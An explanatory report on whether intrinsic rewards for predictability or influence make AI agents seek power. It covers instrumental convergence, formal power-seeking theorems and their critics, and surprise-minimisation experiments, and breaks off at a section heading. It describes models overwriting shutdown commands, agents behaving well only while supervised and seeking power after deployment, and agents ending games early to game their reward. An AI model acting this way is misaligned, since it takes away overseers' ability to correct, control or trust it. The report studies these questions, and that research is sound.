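# Do objectives that reward control of the environment make AI agents seek power?

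## What are intrinsic objectives, and what would count as power-seeking?

An intrinsic objective is a reward that an AI agent computes from its own observations, beliefs or influence, rather than from success at a task that someone else has set. Some intrinsic objectives reward an agent for keeping its surroundings predictable, and others for having a large effect on what happens next. Researchers designed them to get useful behaviour without writing a separate score for every task. But they also reward some form of control, which raises the worry that a sufficiently capable agent would extend that control to people, or would stop people from changing what it had arranged. Whether this worry is right depends on how the rewards work and on what "power" means, since AI researchers use the word for at least four different things.

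### A robot in a nine-cell room

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For example, a small robot, the *agent*, might move around a room whose floor is a three-by-three grid. On each turn it moves up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it hits a wall. A parcel lies in one corner, a ball rolls about, and now and then a person comes in and moves things. The *state* is the whole situation at one moment, here the positions of the robot, parcel, ball and person. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each move in each state, and the robot learns by adjusting it. The *reward* is a number that follows each move, here 1 when the robot reaches the parcel and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one run, which ends when the robot reaches the parcel or has made twenty moves, and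 then everything returns to its starting place.

Designers usually make later rewards count for less, which is called *discounting*. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 on the first move, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. If the robot starts in the corner opposite the parcel, the shortest route takes four moves and is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. A six-move detour is worth about 0.59, so the robot does better by taking the shortest route. A factor close to 1 gives distant consequences nearly the same weight as immediate ones, which matters whenever an agent could gain something now that is useful only later.

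The reward for reaching the parcel is extrinsic. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) uses that word for a reward that an expert supplies for a particular task. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) calls a reward intrinsic if it depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime. The distinction comes from psychology, where the usual example is a pupil who does mathematics homework out of interest rather than for the grade. Extrinsic motivation can still be internal. Aubret and colleagues classify hunger this way because a hungry animal acts to get food. Many systems add an intrinsic reward to a task reward, with a weight on each.

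### Surprise, entropy and mutual information

Most of the objectives in this report use mathematics from information theory. If the agent's model gave an observation probability *p* beforehand, the *surprise* of that observation is −log₂ *p* bits. Heads on a fair coin has probability ½, so its surprise is 1 bit. If the model gave each of four cells probability ¼ of containing the ball, finding the ball in any one of them has a surprise of 2 bits. An event to which the model gave probability 1 has a surprise of 0 bits.

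*Entropy* is average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For the fair coin this is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit, and for the four equally likely cells it is 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because tails is very surprising (3.32 bits) but rare. An agent's *state visitation* is the distribution of states it passes through over an episode, and this distribution also has an entropy. If we count only position, a robot that divides its time evenly among four cells has a visitation entropy of 2 bits, and one that never moves has an entropy of zero.

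*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another. For an action A and the next state S′ it is

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A),

where H(S′) is the entropy of the next state and H(S′ | A) is the entropy that remains once the action is known. Belikov works this out for a grid like the robot's. In the central cell, with all four moves equally likely, the next cell has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the move removes all of it, so the move carries 2 bits about where the robot ends up. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall. The robot stays put half the time and enters each neighbouring cell a quarter of the time, which gives 1.5 bits. Now make the floor so slippery that the robot in the centre slides into a random neighbouring cell whatever move it chose. The entropy of the next cell is still 2 bits, but the mutual information is zero, because the move makes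 no difference.

### Rewards for order, for influence and for leaving things alone

Surprise minimisation rewards an agent for predictability. The agent keeps a running model of the states it has met and earns more for reaching states that are likely under that model. If the ball has spent half the episode in one corner, finding it there again earns a reward of log₂ ½ = −1, while finding it in a cell where it has spent an eighth of the time earns −3. The robot can raise its reward by pushing the ball into the corner and holding it there. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a reward of this kind, and the agents learned to play Tetris and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling, with no reward specific to either task.

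Empowerment rewards an agent for its potential influence, measured roughly as the most information its actions could carry about what it later senses. An agent has more empowerment in the centre of a room than in a corner, and more when the door is unlocked than when it is locked. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because it adds to what they could do.

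Penalties for changing the environment work differently, since designers normally subtract them from a task reward. A robot that knocks over a vase on its way to the parcel still gets the full task reward, so the penalty is meant to make the longer route around the vase score higher. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such methods, describes measures that compare the present state with a baseline state and penalize the agent for states that have become harder to reach. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) scores reachability as a discount factor raised to the number of steps needed. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state three steps away scores 0.73, and a state that can't be reached scores 0. Smashing the vase reduces the score of every state with an intact vase to 0. These penalties are borderline cases of intrinsic objectives, but they belong here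 because they too can give an agent a reason to keep things as they were.

All of these differ from the more familiar intrinsic reward for novelty. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) rewarded agents when events departed from their learned model's predictions, and the agents explored efficiently on several hard benchmarks. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) distinguishes novelty in the narrow sense (visiting rarely seen states) from information gain (collecting data that improve the model), and discusses both alongside empowerment. In the nine-cell room, a novelty reward gives a robot reason to follow the ball around, whereas a predictability reward gives it reason to stop the ball. Berseth (2020), in *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos*, reports the same contrast in Tetris, where a novelty-seeking agent piled up ever more varied patterns of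 blocks instead of clearing them.

There is an easy way to earn each of these rewards. Belikov points out that an agent rewarded for prediction errors can get stuck watching a source of noise, and that an empowerment-driven agent can get stuck flipping a switch with many settings. An agent rewarded for predictability may earn its reward just as easily by looking away from the ball. So it is far from obvious in advance that any of these agents will take control of its surroundings.

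### Why researchers want such rewards

A robot wandering at random soon finds the parcel in a room with nine cells, but it might never find it in a building with a thousand rooms, and an agent that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from. Aubret and colleagues describe this as a main weakness of deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. They say it mostly fails when rewards are sparse, and that what an agent learns for one task is hard to reuse in another. An intrinsic reward gives the agent a signal at every step and needs no expert to write it. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe the hope that agents trained this way will learn tasks with sparse rewards faster, or pick up general skills that people can later adapt to a purpose.

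The reward for predictability is inspired by homeostasis, the way living things hold their internal conditions steady. Berseth and colleagues observe that every organism carves out a niche more orderly than the world around it, and they give the example of people building cities to control the effects of heat, cold and storms. The example is especially relevant to power-seeking because people achieved those steady conditions by taking over much of the landscape.

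Artificial curiosity is the other main precursor. In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving an agent an internal reward that depends on how boring its environment is, so that it avoids both fully predictable and purely random situations. Salge and colleagues also describe homeokinesis, a forerunner of surprise minimisation from the late 1990s, in which an agent acts so that an adaptive model can predict the results well. Agents with such mechanisms tended to settle in stable, easily predictable surroundings, so researchers had to add something to keep the behaviour interesting. The inventors of empowerment, which dates from 2005, reasoned that evolution gives organisms very sparse feedback, so a general preference for being able to affect things might serve as a stand-in for fitness.

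### Four things that people call power-seeking

Philosophers have long disagreed about what power is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* describes a split between power-over, getting someone else to do what you want, and power-to, an ability to act. Writers on AI switch between these senses, often within a single argument, and add a third.

*Controlling objects* means bringing things into a certain condition and keeping them there. The robot that pins the ball in the corner does this. Rhinehart and colleagues also trained an agent that learned to find moving particles in a simulated room and stop them. An agent that plays perfect Tetris controls the board completely but has no power over anyone, because the game has no people in it.

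*Keeping options open* means staying able to reach many different outcomes. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use "power" in roughly this sense, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that power-seeking is "not about robots wanting to dominate humans". Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, give the example of a traveller who carries taxi money in case the bus to the airport breaks down. The money makes the traveller more powerful without making the other passengers worse off. They contrast this kind of power with control over resources that matter to humanity, including the ability to direct other people. The president of the United States has a great deal of such control, but the office would hinder anyone who wanted to play professional baseball.

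*Resisting correction or shutdown* means preventing people from changing an agent or turning it off. *SysAdmin* (2026), a benchmark that places a model in the role of an autonomous system administrator, lists it among the indicators of power-seeking. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, notes that experimenters use it as a proxy for power-seeking in general. It describes an experiment in which models working through mathematics problems were told to shut themselves down midway and sometimes overwrote the shutdown command. Resisting shutdown is related to power because an agent that is off can achieve nothing. But a model that overwrites a shutdown command has removed only one of its operators' means of control, and has gained no say over anything else they do. The proxy can also fail to detect power, since a system might obey every shutdown command and still,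 while it runs, come to decide much of what people see and choose.

*Gaining power over people* means becoming able to direct what people do or limit what they can bring about. The robot would have some of this power if it held the only key to the room and set the conditions for letting the person in. Warnings about catastrophe concern this kind of power on a very large scale.

The Tetris case shows that an agent can control objects without gaining power over people, but the same kind of objective could still lead to power over people when they are present. A reward for predictability depends on how probable the state is and doesn't distinguish people from objects. A person who keeps coming in and moving the ball is therefore another source of surprise. If the robot can lock the door, the reward that favoured pinning the ball may also favour locking the door. Whether trained agents actually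 do this is an empirical question.

### Power as a means and power as the reward

An agent can seek power because power helps it achieve something else, or because its reward measures power directly. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, distinguishes *final* goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from *instrumental* goals, which it pursues because they help with the final ones. If the parcel robot props a door open, it does so to get at parcels. A robot with an empowerment reward would value the open door even if there were no parcels to fetch. Salge and colleagues note that zero empowerment amounts to the agent's death, so an agent that maximises empowerment has a built-in aversion to death. The parcel robot, by contrast, would have to work out that it can't fetch parcels when switched off.

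Surprise minimisation falls between these cases, partly because the word "intrinsic" is ambiguous. The reward is intrinsic in that the agent computes it from its own experience, but control is only a means to it, and a naturally quiet room would work just as well. An objective can therefore be intrinsic without being an intrinsic desire for power. Of the rewards described above, only empowerment comes close to being both.

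Training might also make agents value power for its own sake, even if nobody wrote that into the reward. In *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, Alexander Turner, the lead author of the 2021 paper on optimal policies, argues that this may happen to agents trained on many tasks where gaining power helps. One commenter objected that this is no different from ordinary instrumental behaviour, since an agent that buys a little spare computing capacity to be safe is being prudent, much like someone who buys insurance. Turner replied, in another commenter's paraphrase, that an agent with this preference would seek power without any wider plan that called for it. The two accounts predict much the same behaviour on ordinary tasks, so an experimenter would have to test situations where extra power has no plausible use.

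Current definitions differ on what counts as power-seeking. *SysAdmin* counts actions that are unrelated to the goal a person specified, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* applies the term to effective strategies for reaching that goal. An agent that takes extra access rights because they speed up its task fits the second definition much better than the first.

Power-seeking also varies in how much power an agent seeks and how much it would harm others to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that power can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it, since agents usually care about more than one thing. An agent may also pursue some power but stop far short of disempowering humanity, just as most people want to be paid for their work but very few would rob a bank.

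## Does almost any goal give an agent a reason to seek power?

A robot might prop a door open only to reach parcels. Robots with many other jobs, such as collecting litter or watching for fires, would also do better with the door open. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is the general claim that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. If a strong form of the thesis is true, an agent rewarded for predictability or influence will seek power simply because it has a goal, and the details of the reward hardly matter.

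### From drives to a forecast of catastrophe

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. Such systems would try to improve themselves, avoid harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Almost all would also guard against changes to their utility functions, the numerical scores they use to rank outcomes.

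Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, paired this idea with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Orthogonality implies that we can't infer an agent's goals from its intelligence, but convergence implies that we can still predict some of what it will do. Bostrom lists five convergent means: self-preservation, preserving one's goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. His later book *Superintelligence* gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of π. It would still have reason to acquire physical resources without limit and to remove threats, and it might treat people as both resources and threats.

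*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) uses this idea in the best-known argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The argument has six steps, each conditional on the ones before, about what will happen by 2070. The first two are that it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. The third is that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The last three are that some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways, that this will scale up until humanity as a whole has lost its power, and that this loss would be an existential catastrophe.

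Some critics reply that people seek power because evolution selected for it, and that AI systems have no such history. Carlsmith answers that the argument relies on power being useful for pursuing objectives, not on a comparison with humans. He takes a different version of the criticism more seriously, which is that AI designers, unlike evolution, will be trying to produce agents that don't seek power, and may not find this very hard.

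### Counting goals in a small graph

To test the claim that power is useful for most goals, we need a definition of power and a way to count goals. Turner and colleagues supplied both. They define the POWER of a state, in capitals to mark the technical sense, as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total reward that an agent could collect starting from s, and E is an average over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't affect. The factor in front converts the discounted total into an average reward per step. So a state has high POWER if an agent there could do well under many different reward functions. This is power over the agent's own options, and other people aren't part of the definition.

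Suppose the robot is in a corridor and can shut itself down for good, enter a room on the left with one resting place, or enter a room on the right with two resting places, A and B. Once it enters a room, it can't leave. Each state has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. This includes the off state, because some goals are best served by the robot being off, and the robot keeps collecting that reward after shutdown.

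If the off state's reward is R, staying off earns a total of R/(1 − γ). Subtracting the first R leaves γR/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves R, which is ½ on average. The resting place on the left also averages ½. In the right-hand room the robot can pick the better of A and B, and the larger of two such random numbers averages ⅔.

There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states. A robot patient enough to care only about where it ends up will go to the state with reward 4.

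| Choice | End states | POWER | Reward assignments that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | ½ | 6 of 24 |
| Go left | 1 | ½ | 6 of 24 |
| Go right | 2 | ⅔ | 12 of 24 |

The robot stays on in 18 of the 24 cases, and it chooses the room with more options in half of them. (This graph simplifies one in the paper, where the left room has a second state that the agent can visit but not stay in. With a discount factor of 0.9, that raises the room's POWER to about 0.59.)

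Turner and colleagues prove the general result by symmetry, without listing cases. If an assignment makes left better than right, swapping the left room's reward with A's makes right better than left. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favour right as favour left. Right is also favoured when B has a higher reward than both A and the left room, and the swap never produces these assignments. In total, 16 assignments favour right and 8 favour left. The proof works for any four numbers. It requires only that the right branch contain a copy of the left branch and something more. In the paper, "most" reward functions means most of the rearrangements of any given reward function.

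For patient agents, the theorems cover many environments in which the agent can be shut down or destroyed. In Pac-Man, moving into a nearby ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost. POWER-seeking can also be harmless. The results suggest that a robot will tend not to smash a vase straight away, because smashing it removes options.

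Having more POWER does not by definition make an option more likely to be the best choice, as a counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows. From one starting point, going north keeps three possible endings available, and going north-east keeps only two of them. North has the higher POWER, ¾ against ⅔. Yet north-east is the best choice with probability ⅔, because going north is a detour unless the agent's goal is the third ending.

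The theorems apply to optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal agents will also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They add that nobody yet understands formally whether, when or why POWER-seeking takes power away from other agents. The results therefore support the claim that optimal agents tend to keep their options open, but the argument for catastrophe needs the further claim that they would take power from people.

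### Agents that fall short of optimal

Results about optimal policies are hard to apply to real agents, because real agents can't reliably find most of the options that are theoretically open to them. For example, you could in theory buy the winning lottery ticket, but you don't have the power to win the lottery. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of optimality with *retargetability*, which means that rearranging the inputs to an agent's decision procedure, such as its reward function, can change what the agent ends up doing.

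In the paper's simplified Pac-Man, the agent can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple. Suppose that whenever a setting of its inputs makes it choose the ghost, swapping ghost with cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping ghost with apple makes it choose the apple. Then each setting that leads to the ghost has two counterparts that lead to fruit. When *n* distinct rearrangements always work in this way, at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger group of outcomes as to the smaller. This holds whether the agent finds the best outcome, picks at random or follows some arbitrary rule. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that heads for the ghost whatever its inputs, because that agent isn't retargetable.

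Agents tend to keep their options open only if they choose actions by their consequences. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent has five possible first actions, and Turner and Tadepalli imagine that all of them except climbing down a ladder lead to death. If rewards attach to the actions themselves, most reward settings lead the agent to pick one of the other four and die, but if rewards attach to later outcomes, most settings lead it to climb down and survive.

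The same game suggests why the tendency might grow with ability. An older algorithm, DQN, never gets out of the first room, so changing the reward can't send it anywhere else. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can learn to leave the room for a sword if the sword is worth more than the key in the room. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since a method is useful largely because it can train an agent for many tasks. They call the extension to real-world agents speculation.

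### Agents that people have trained

Nobody chooses an AI system's goals at random, so a count over all possible goals may be a poor guide to the systems that developers build. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to meet this objection by counting only goals that fit an agent's training. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For example, researchers trained an agent on levels of the game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the end. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit that training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

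Krakovna and Kramar imagine a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. It can't return to any state it met in training. Training did not constrain the rewards that the agent's goal assigns to the new states, so rearranging those rewards gives another goal that fits the training. In their model, the agent receives the off state's reward only once, but it can collect the reward of a revisitable state repeatedly. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of the off state and a revisitable state produces a goal that favours carrying on. With *n* suitable states there are *n* such swaps, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine suitable states, that is at least 90%.

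The discount factor determines which states are suitable, because the discounted number of visits has to exceed one. With a factor of 0.9, any state where the agent can stay indefinitely is suitable if the agent can reach it within 22 steps. With a factor of 0.5, the state has to be one step away. Agents that give more weight to the future are therefore more likely to avoid shutdown.

This result depends on strong assumptions, most of which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent has to learn a goal at all, and training has to pick that goal at random from the compatible set. No reward can be negative, because an agent that received a negative reward at every further step would have a reason to shut down early. The most important assumption is that the new situation shares no states with training. In practice we would expect an agent to value an unfamiliar room at least partly as it valued similar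 rooms in training, so we couldn't rearrange the values as freely. The proof establishes that agents are likely to avoid shutdown where training has given them no guidance.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a more worrying account, in which training reinforces misaligned goals. An agent with such goals behaves well while its supervisors are watching if it expects them to penalise bad behaviour. This earns it high reward, which strengthens the misaligned goals behind the good behaviour. After deployment, it seeks power more openly.

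Thorstad expects broad training to have the opposite effect. The standard examples of agents learning the wrong goal, such as one that collected keys and ignored the chests that the keys opened, involve very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands what people would object to. But an agent that behaved well only under supervision would give the same answer, so we can't tell from the exchange which account is right.

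### Do more options mean more power?

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random. Like Thorstad, he first points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many of his ends, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Likewise, an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and develop advanced technology, because that would delay the milk.

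Gallow then shows that, for any two one-off acts, random desires are just as likely to favour one as the other. This is compatible with the 16-to-8 count in the corridor because "go right" covers two plans, resting at A and resting at B, and each is individually as likely to be best as resting on the left. When an agent makes a series of choices, Gallow finds the same effect, a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later. He also finds biases towards preserving one's desires and towards acts that leave less to chance, but none towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources as such.

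The biases can also conflict. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online discussion of a draft, Gallow explained that having many follow-ups makes an act more likely to be chosen, but being less able to predict where it will lead makes the agent less likely to choose it. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in a case that a commenter raised. The bias against chance can be weak. In an example from *Instrumental Divergence*, an agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

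The disagreement is partly about what goals an agent can have. The corridor model attaches rewards only to states, so the robot doesn't care how it reached a state. Gallow thinks real agents might care. A machine that values calculating π might dislike stopping to acquire more hardware, even if it would end up calculating more digits. Allowing such goals weakens the case for convergence. But Gallow also assumes that how much an agent values one possible world tells us nothing about how much it values any other. This is hard to believe of an agent that wants milk, since it presumably values most worlds with milk in them.

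Philosophers also dispute the individual items on Bostrom's list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation is the only item on the list that Gallow finds a bias towards. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and finds problems with the accounts philosophers have offered.

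### What counts as one option?

Thorstad objects to the counting itself. Suppose a designer replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a set of connected states in which the robot harmlessly counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has five states, the corridor has eight end states. Dreamland is then the best choice under five-eighths of the reward assignments, and the right-hand room under only a quarter. The counting method, which predicted that the robot would avoid shutdown, now predicts that it will choose to confine itself to Dreamland.

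A defender of the theorems could accept this, but then the danger is easy to fix. Or they could reply that a sensible agent would see no real difference between the five kinds of sheep-counting and would value them all equally. That seems right, but then the number of states doesn't determine how likely an agent is to choose them, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number.

One fix is to count features that an agent might care about instead of counting states. Turner and Tadepalli do something like this in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where they assign a value to each kind of item and rearrange those values. Splitting the off state into five would then change nothing, because the new states contain no new items. But choosing the features requires assumptions about what the agent is likely to want. This looks like the best fix available, but it gives up the idea that we can predict power-seeking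 without knowing anything about an agent's goals.

Thorstad also questions why rearranged goals should matter to an agent that doesn't have them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a robber, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would make most rearrangements criminal without making him any more dangerous. Counting rearrangements is informative only if the process that produced an agent could easily have produced the rearranged versions. Krakovna and Kramar's result can be read as an attempt to show that it could, at least for situations unlike anything in training.

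### How much power would be enough?

An agent can seek some power and stop far short of disempowering humanity, so Thorstad argues that the catastrophe argument requires the much stronger claim that many kinds of agent would go that far. In his view, the theorems would help to explain why people couldn't simply switch off an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but they don't show that an agent would try. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without destroying all their rivals, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

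The definition of POWER gives a rough estimate of how much extra options are worth. If rewards are independent and random between 0 and 1, an agent that can choose among *k* end states has a POWER of *k*/(*k* + 1). Ten end states give 0.91 and a thousand give 0.999, so an agent with ten has little to gain from the other 990. But this depends heavily on the rewards. If only one of the thousand end states is worth anything to the agent, a random ten will include it only 1% of the time, so the agent would give up a lot for access to all of them.

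Tarsney makes this dependence exact. He measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over final outcomes that it can bring about. If one branch of a decision offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If that branch's range is wider in every direction, as it might be with extra money or computing power, an agent with any preferences at all will choose that branch. Survival usually increases an agent's power on this measure, because a living agent can generally do nothing and get whatever would have happened after its death. Gallow objects that definitions like these make the thesis trivial, since free birthday candles would be useful in the same sense. Tarsney replies that his results also predict what agents will give up for power, because an agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome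 in exchange for a range that is wider in every direction.

But most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to ½, leaving ⅙ for each of the rest. An agent that is content with everything except one disaster gets an expected utility of 1 from the first branch and ⅚ from the second, while an agent that cares about only one outcome gets ⅓ and ½. Which branch gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

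Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may have limited predictive use, except where an agent could gain near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Such power is attractive to almost any agent that maximises expected utility. An agent with a good chance of getting it might therefore make large sacrifices along the way, unless its prospects were already very good. The thesis would be much less useful for prediction in a world with many competing powers, where no agent can hope to come close to near-absolute power.

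Tarsney doesn't settle when seeking power for oneself means taking it from others. If friends ordering pizza would each accept any topping another suggested, each has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. Gaining power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. So whether keeping options open leads to gaining power over people depends on what the agent wants and whether people obstruct it.

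### From most goals to one goal

These theorems don't establish what an agent with one particular objective will do. Turner and colleagues point out that their results apply even when we know an agent's reward function exactly. But in that case the results show only that most rearrangements of the function favour keeping options open, and the agent acts on the original function, which may be an exception.

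A reward for predictability can lead an agent to choose the place with fewer options. Suppose nothing happens in the left-hand room, while in the right-hand room a ball rolls at random among four cells that the robot can see from both A and B. A robot with a good model of each room would face no surprise on the left and 2 bits of surprise per step on the right. It would go left, even though the right-hand room has more options and higher POWER. Rearranging the rewards to favour the right-hand room would produce a robot that seeks out noise, which is a different objective. If the robot could stop the ball, the right-hand room would become about as predictable as the left, and the robot would have little reason to prefer either.

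The theorems also don't fit this reward very well. They assign a fixed reward to each state, but the reward for predictability depends on what the agent has experienced so far. It is also the logarithm of a probability, so in an example like this one it is never positive, which violates Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that no reward is negative. If an agent stopped collecting reward when it shut down, shutting down could even be its best way to avoid further surprise. We have to work out from the reward and the environment whether the agent would control its surroundings, hide from them or switch itself off.

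## Does rewarding predictability make an agent control its surroundings or hide from them?

An agent rewarded for predictability could stop whatever is surprising it, move somewhere quiet, or end the episode. Agents trained this way since 2019 have done all three. Small changes in what an agent could see, or in how a game ended, were enough to change which of these it did. In almost all of these experiments, control means controlling objects such as blocks, particles, boxes and simulated monsters.

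### How surprise minimisation works

In SMiRL, the method of Berseth and colleagues, the reward for reaching a new state *s* is log *p*(*s*), where *p* is the agent's model of the states it has seen so far in the episode. The agent then refits the model to include the new state. It resets the model at the start of each episode but keeps improving its policy across episodes.

For each cell of a board four cells wide and ten high, the Tetris model stores only the fraction of frames so far in which a block filled that cell. The reward is the sum, over all 40 cells, of the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the cell's current state. If a block has filled a cell in one of the ten frames so far, finding the cell empty adds log₂ 0.9, or −0.15, to the reward, and finding it filled adds log₂ 0.1, or −3.32. A tower that climbs into rows that have usually been empty therefore lowers the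 reward sharply, and clearing a row brings the board back towards states that have been common so far.

But the model also adapts to change. If the cell stays filled for the next 20 frames, the fraction rises to 21 in 30. The penalty is then only 0.51 bits for a filled cell and 1.74 bits for an empty one. So the reward favours whatever the agent has seen most often in this episode, rather than tidiness as such, and an agent can make a state familiar just by staying in it.

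This is why the policy needs the model's parameters as input as well as the board. The same board can earn a high reward at one moment and a low one later, and an agent given only the board couldn't tell which to expect. SMiRL gives the policy the 40 fractions and the number of frames so far. The number of frames matters because one new frame can move a fraction by up to 1/11 after ten frames, but by no more than 1/500 after 499, so the agent can change what counts as normal more easily early in an episode. With this information added to the state, a fixed rule determines the reward, so standard learning algorithms apply.

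When the agent earns reward by lowering its expected surprise, it also lowers an upper limit on the entropy of the states it visits. Expected surprise under any model is at least as large as this entropy, and the two are equal when the model is accurate.

For a robot's joints, which can take any of a continuous range of positions, the model fits a bell curve to each measurement, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Up to a constant, the reward is then

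−Σ [log σ + (s − μ)²/2σ²],

so the agent loses reward for straying from its average pose and for having a pose that varies widely. This reward uses a probability density, so unlike the logarithm of a probability it can be positive.

### Tetris, fireballs and a cliff

After 3,000 rounds of training, the Tetris agents played almost perfectly and no longer let the blocks reach the top. They did as well as agents that Berseth and colleagues trained on the game's own penalty for losing. In two scenarios from the shooting game *Doom*, where enemies throw fireballs at the player, the agents learned to dodge. Explosions produce unusual images, so avoiding hits also reduces surprise. The results for both games are averages over six training runs.

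The humanoid tasks used a simulated two-dimensional body, with twelve runs for each task. In one, the body started out sliding towards a cliff at a metre per second, and the agent learned to brace itself against the ground at the edge. On a small platform moving backwards, it learned to jump forward to stay on longer. On a narrow pedestal, it learned to keep its footing while random forces pushed it and boxes flew at it. Novelty-seeking agents jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal.

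*Structural Plasticity as Active Inference* (2025) reports a similar result with a very different kind of network, whose units reduce their own local prediction errors. The network learned to balance a pole on a moving cart even when the experimenters removed all punishment for dropping it. A balanced pole produces steadier sensor readings than a falling one.

In each of these tasks, doing nothing leads to more surprise, because blocks keep dropping, enemies keep firing or gravity keeps pulling. The tasks show that a reward for predictability can produce skilled control of objects, but Berseth and colleagues deliberately selected tasks that disturb a passive agent.

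### Losing on purpose

Berseth and colleagues also had to remove an easier way of earning the reward. In *Doom*, the agents at first learned to end the game as soon as they could, because a new game put them back in a familiar starting position. The researchers had to train them in "god mode", a cheat setting that makes the player invulnerable. In *Tetris*, an agent could keep its surprise low by quickly stacking its pieces in a single tower and losing. The researchers changed the game so that a loss emptied the board but didn't end the episode or reset the model's memory. This gave the agents a reason to learn to clear rows.

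An agent whose rewards are all negative has a reason to stop early, as discussed in the previous section. The *Doom* and Tetris agents preferred ending a game early over working to control it, although they weren't choosing to shut down permanently, since another game always followed. They play Tetris well partly because the designers removed the option to end the game early.

Early endings don't fully explain why the agents learned to avoid falling, however. When Berseth and colleagues reran the humanoid tasks with fixed-length episodes, the agents still learned to fall less often from the cliff and the pedestal, though training was difficult on the moving platform.

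### How unstable does the world have to be?

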